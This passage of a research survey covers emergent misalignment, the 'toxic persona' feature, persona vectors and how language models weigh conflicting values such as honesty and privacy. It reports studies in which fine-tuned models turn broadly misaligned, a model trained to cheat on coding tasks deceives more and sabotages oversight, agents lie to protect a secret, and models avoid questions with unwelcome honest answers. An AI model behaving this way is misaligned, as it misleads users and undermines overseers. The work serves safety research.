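To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million units on its middle layer. They used 44 test questions to compare each unit's average activation before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 units whose activation had increased. They then added or subtracted each unit's direction and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" unit. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

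Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses a huge range of text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the model more likely to produce the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on those answers therefore strengthens the model's tendency to imitate that character, and so to do the other things that character would do.

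The unit's activation also served as an early warning when the researchers mixed wrong answers with correct ones in the training data. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the activation had already risen substantially at 5%. The models trained on 5% bad data still scored 0% for misalignment, so the rise predicted only what more bad data would do. A model trained to cheat on programming problems is a better example. It also scored 0% on the main test, but the unit was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

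Both results are easier to get when researchers already know what they are looking for. Wang and colleagues had selected the unit because it controlled a known kind of misalignment. When they ranked units using only the fine-tuning data, this one was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognize its importance among the others.

Other groups have since found similar features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

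A model's activations before fine-tuning can be used to forecast where misalignment will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far the original model's activations for a test question lie from the average for the planned training questions. In all twelve settings, the further away a question was, the less fine-tuning affected the answer. The reported correlations come from whichever layer gave the best result, so they probably overstate how well a forecast would do with a layer chosen in advance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

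These forecasts rely on similarity, like the observation that SCAN networks represented "jump" differently from other verbs, and don't require the model to combine anything. Factors other than similarity also affect how widely misbehaviour spreads. In the artificial tasks of *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misbehaviour on a hard task spread more widely if the model had seen more of it in pretraining, but this made little difference for an easy task.

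A forecast also has to be good enough to act on. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that uses the training data, the model and the test to predict misalignment significantly better than chance. Editing real training data according to the system's signals often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether the models' behaviour improved.

### Persona vectors

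Researchers can also look for a trait directly, without an autoencoder. Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* at Anthropic in 2025. They had a model answer the same questions with and without a trait, such as flattery, and used the difference between the average activations as the vector, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth. Projecting other activations onto this vector measures how far they point in that direction. Chen and colleagues found that projecting training data onto a persona vector predicted how fine-tuning on those data would change the trait. Before training, a developer could therefore identify data that would make a model more flattering.

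The directions seem to persist through training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early stages of a model's pretraining still steered the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. But a vector that keeps working in the same model may still fail on a different kind of text. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), Subbiah, Hall and McKeown extracted 36 vectors for writing styles from short questions, then used them to steer summaries and emails, where many of the styles became much weaker. They warn that using such vectors to monitor training data may be unreliable when the data differ from the examples used to extract the vector. They did not test monitoring, and a style such as rhyming may transfer less well than a trait such as flattery.

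### Adding one trait to another

Each of these forecasts concerns a single direction, but a single direction did not fully account for misbehaviour even in the OpenAI experiments. Steering with the toxic persona unit produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single unit reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. To predict such patterns, we need to know what happens when several directions are active together.

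If traits are separate factors, adding the vectors for two traits should produce both at full strength. This happens in some cases. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for "inventive" raised that trait to 88.4 out of 100, and one for "nervous" raised nervousness to 45.6. Adding both vectors gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits by adding both traits' vectors to the activations of Qwen3-8B, and found that only a minority of pairs combined successfully. A pair counted as successful if both traits scored at least 50 and neither scored more than 20 points lower than it did alone.

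| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both traits remained strong | 64 |
| One trait dominated | 67 |
| Both traits weakened | 40 |

Both traits weakened in 40 pairs, and in all of these the model had shown neither trait strongly before steering. This happened in none of the 51 pairs that included a trait the model already showed by default. Some of the failures may have come from steering too strongly, because the researchers applied both vectors at maximum strength in the same layer.

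Reducing the strength also weakens the intended effect. Subbiah and colleagues tried five ways of combining two style vectors in each of two models, and average expression of the styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100. The methods that kept the text most coherent usually weakened the styles most. With four vectors, most methods produced no trace of the intended styles. Combining changes to a model's weights instead of its activations has a similar effect. In *Personality Vector* (2025), the correlation between intended and measured personality was about 0.9 for one trait at a time, but 0.58 when the researchers merged five.

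*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, if the directions for two traits point partly in opposite ways, no amount of the second vector can produce both traits. If the directions are at right angles, subtracting the second vector suppresses its trait and preserves the first, which is a reasonable version of "A and not B". These results concern what a researcher can do to a model by adding vectors, so they don't show how the model itself combines two values when a request calls for both.

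### Do preferences add up?

Preferences offer another way to look for combination, because we can ask whether the value of a complex outcome follows from the values of its parts. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and fitted these numbers so that

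probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability, with 0.5 for no gap. The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the activations, and in larger models they did almost as well as the fitted numbers.

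The test of combination used lotteries. If a model values outcomes consistently, the utility of a lottery should be

U(lottery) = *p*₁ × U(outcome 1) + *p*₂ × U(outcome 2) + …,

where the *p*s are the probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.5. Larger models came closer to this rule. They also came closer when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome that a Democrat wins the US presidency in 2028, whose value should depend on the values of the possible candidates.

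This resembles a compositional code, but a lottery is an easy case because only one of its outcomes occurs, and the probabilities determine how much each one counts. The parts of a bundle all arrive together and can interact. For example, someone might want a parrot or a cat, but not both in the same house. Knowing that a model follows the rule for lotteries isn't enough to predict how it values bundles, or how it chooses between two values when it can't satisfy both.

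Critics of Mazeika and colleagues doubt that models have a single set of utilities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models repeated choices, including whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers showed that a single ranking with independent random noise could not produce the cycles they found.

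A mixture of rankings can produce circular preferences even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model follows each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in two thirds of cases each. Mixtures often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, but the number of rankings needed varied greatly. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the car dilemmas and about three for judging jokes. If the mixture is real, we can't predict from an average ranking which ranking will determine a particular answer.

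Language models' judgments about money fail a related test. The difference between what a person would pay for each of two items should equal the payment that makes swapping them fair. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models' estimates for relations like this one and concluded that no single utility function could reproduce the answers faithfully. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor the main psychological theory of human choice under risk captured how Gemma-2-9B chooses between gambles. Because Gemma-2-9B is a small model, this result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that consistency improves with size.

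Even consistent preferences may not affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and used them to predict new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the models that if the text won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low.

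| Comparison | How often blind judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to work hard | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when told to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not make them do so. Obviously harmful outcomes did lead to worse work. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time in open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. That finding is compatible with the writing results, because naming a painting is a choice between outcomes and writing a better essay is not. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe later actions substantially better than those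 the models state. The utilities thus seem to predict behaviour best when it resembles the behaviour used to measure them.

### When honesty and privacy conflict

Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest, using questions where nothing is secret, and separately trains it to protect privacy, using requests where refusing misleads nobody. The model then becomes the agent of an employee who wants to avoid a project for a private reason, and a colleague asks it why. We can write the appeal of each possible response as

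score = *h* × honest + *p* × private + *t* × task,

where "honest", "private" and "task" are 1 if the response is honest, keeps the secret and gets the employee what she wants, and 0 otherwise. The weights *h*, *p* and *t* are positive. A false excuse scores *p* + *t*, revealing the reason scores *h* + *t*, and declining to explain scores *h* + *p* if it means she loses the argument.

| *h*, *p*, *t* | False excuse | Reveal the reason | Decline to explain | Response chosen |
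|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Decline |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Reveal |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | False excuse |

The model gives up whichever value has the smallest weight. We can't determine which one that is from its training, because only one of honesty and privacy was at stake in each example and any positive weights would have given the right answer. We also can't determine it from a unit that is active when honesty and privacy are both relevant, because that unit could be equally active in all three rows.

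Logical operations can't select a response, because "honest AND private AND gets what she wants" rules out all three. We could drop one condition, but AND and NOT don't determine which. Values need a rule for weighing them, and a model could represent honesty and privacy well without weighing them as its developers would want.

Taraz and colleagues' agents behaved as if such weights existed and were easy to change. Without a confidentiality instruction, 71% of the agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong one to 1%. Meanwhile, the share of agents that deceived no one fell from 38% to about 20%, so the agents protected the secret better partly by being less honest.

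The weights given to different values seem to depend on the situation as well as the model. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol deceived nobody. When the researchers gave agents a ready-made excuse, a movable meeting at the same time as Bob's, gpt-5.6-sol presented it as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. Kimi-k3 deceived in every run of the main experiment but rarely used the excuse. The test with the excuse had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may explain part of the change in gpt-5.6-sol.

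Che and Wu looked for something like these weights in the activations of five small open models. They wrote requests that put two values in conflict and had another language model judge which value each response had favoured. They then gave each value a number λ and predicted the result of a conflict from

(λ of the first value − λ of the second) × position along a shared direction.

If this works, a researcher who has studied honesty against helpfulness and privacy against helpfulness can predict honesty against privacy without any examples of that conflict. On pairs left out of the fitting, the average score across models was 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictions were better for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy than for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

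These scores come from activations averaged over the whole response, so the model had already resolved the conflict when the researchers made the prediction. The researchers could also predict the result before the response began, with scores of 0.79 to 0.88, but only with labelled examples of the same conflict. As in the work on role-filler codes, the pairs were new to the researchers' formula but not necessarily to the models.

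One of the failed predictions was for honesty against privacy, where Che and Wu used ten other conflicts and got the direction backwards. When they repeated the calculation on random resamples of the requests, the direction was wrong 88% of the time for Qwen2.5-14B and 85% for Mistral-7B. Privacy appeared in only one of the ten conflicts, against autonomy, so they had little data for estimating its number. Adding more conflicts between protective values improved the prediction.

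The calculated directions did have causal effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along them shifted the balance between two values as intended for all eight pairs tested, which did not include honesty against privacy. The average shift was 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to each pair's own examples and 3.2 for random directions.

### Do values carry over to new situations?

The optimistic argument is that language models use the same concepts in many contexts, so a value learned in one should carry over to others. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue that models have value systems which increasingly guide their decisions. When they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, and the change extended to new scenarios. The persona features described by Wang and colleagues could explain how values carry over, and their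 repair of a misaligned model supports this explanation. The model had become misaligned through training on insecure code, but after 35 training steps on correct health advice, it gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time.

Sceptics think an apparent value may be tied to the context in which researchers measured it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference will motivate a model in other contexts. Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", whose answers come from many perspectives in its training data rather than from one stable agent.

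The evidence supports the optimists about single traits. Training on bad advice in one field affects answers in others, and the same internal directions keep their effects across stages of training. But the effect fades for questions unlike the training data, and an entire character may carry over instead of the value the developer intended. For example, rewarding frank answers might strengthen a character who is both frank and rude.

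The sceptics have the better case about priorities between values. Instructions drastically changed the agents' priorities, and the form of the question may change them too. According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), earlier work found that models' priorities shift when researchers replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

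A model that answers every question honestly in an ordinary test could still avoid the questions where honesty matters most when it is given a choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, then had them answer it. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. On average, the models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

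In a stronger test of the optimistic argument, researchers would train a model on conflicts between honesty and helpfulness and between privacy and helpfulness, but none between honesty and privacy. Before the model responds to a conflict between honesty and privacy, they would use its activations to predict how it will resolve it. They would need to control the model's pretraining data, since ordinary text is full of people deciding whether to tell the truth or keep a secret.
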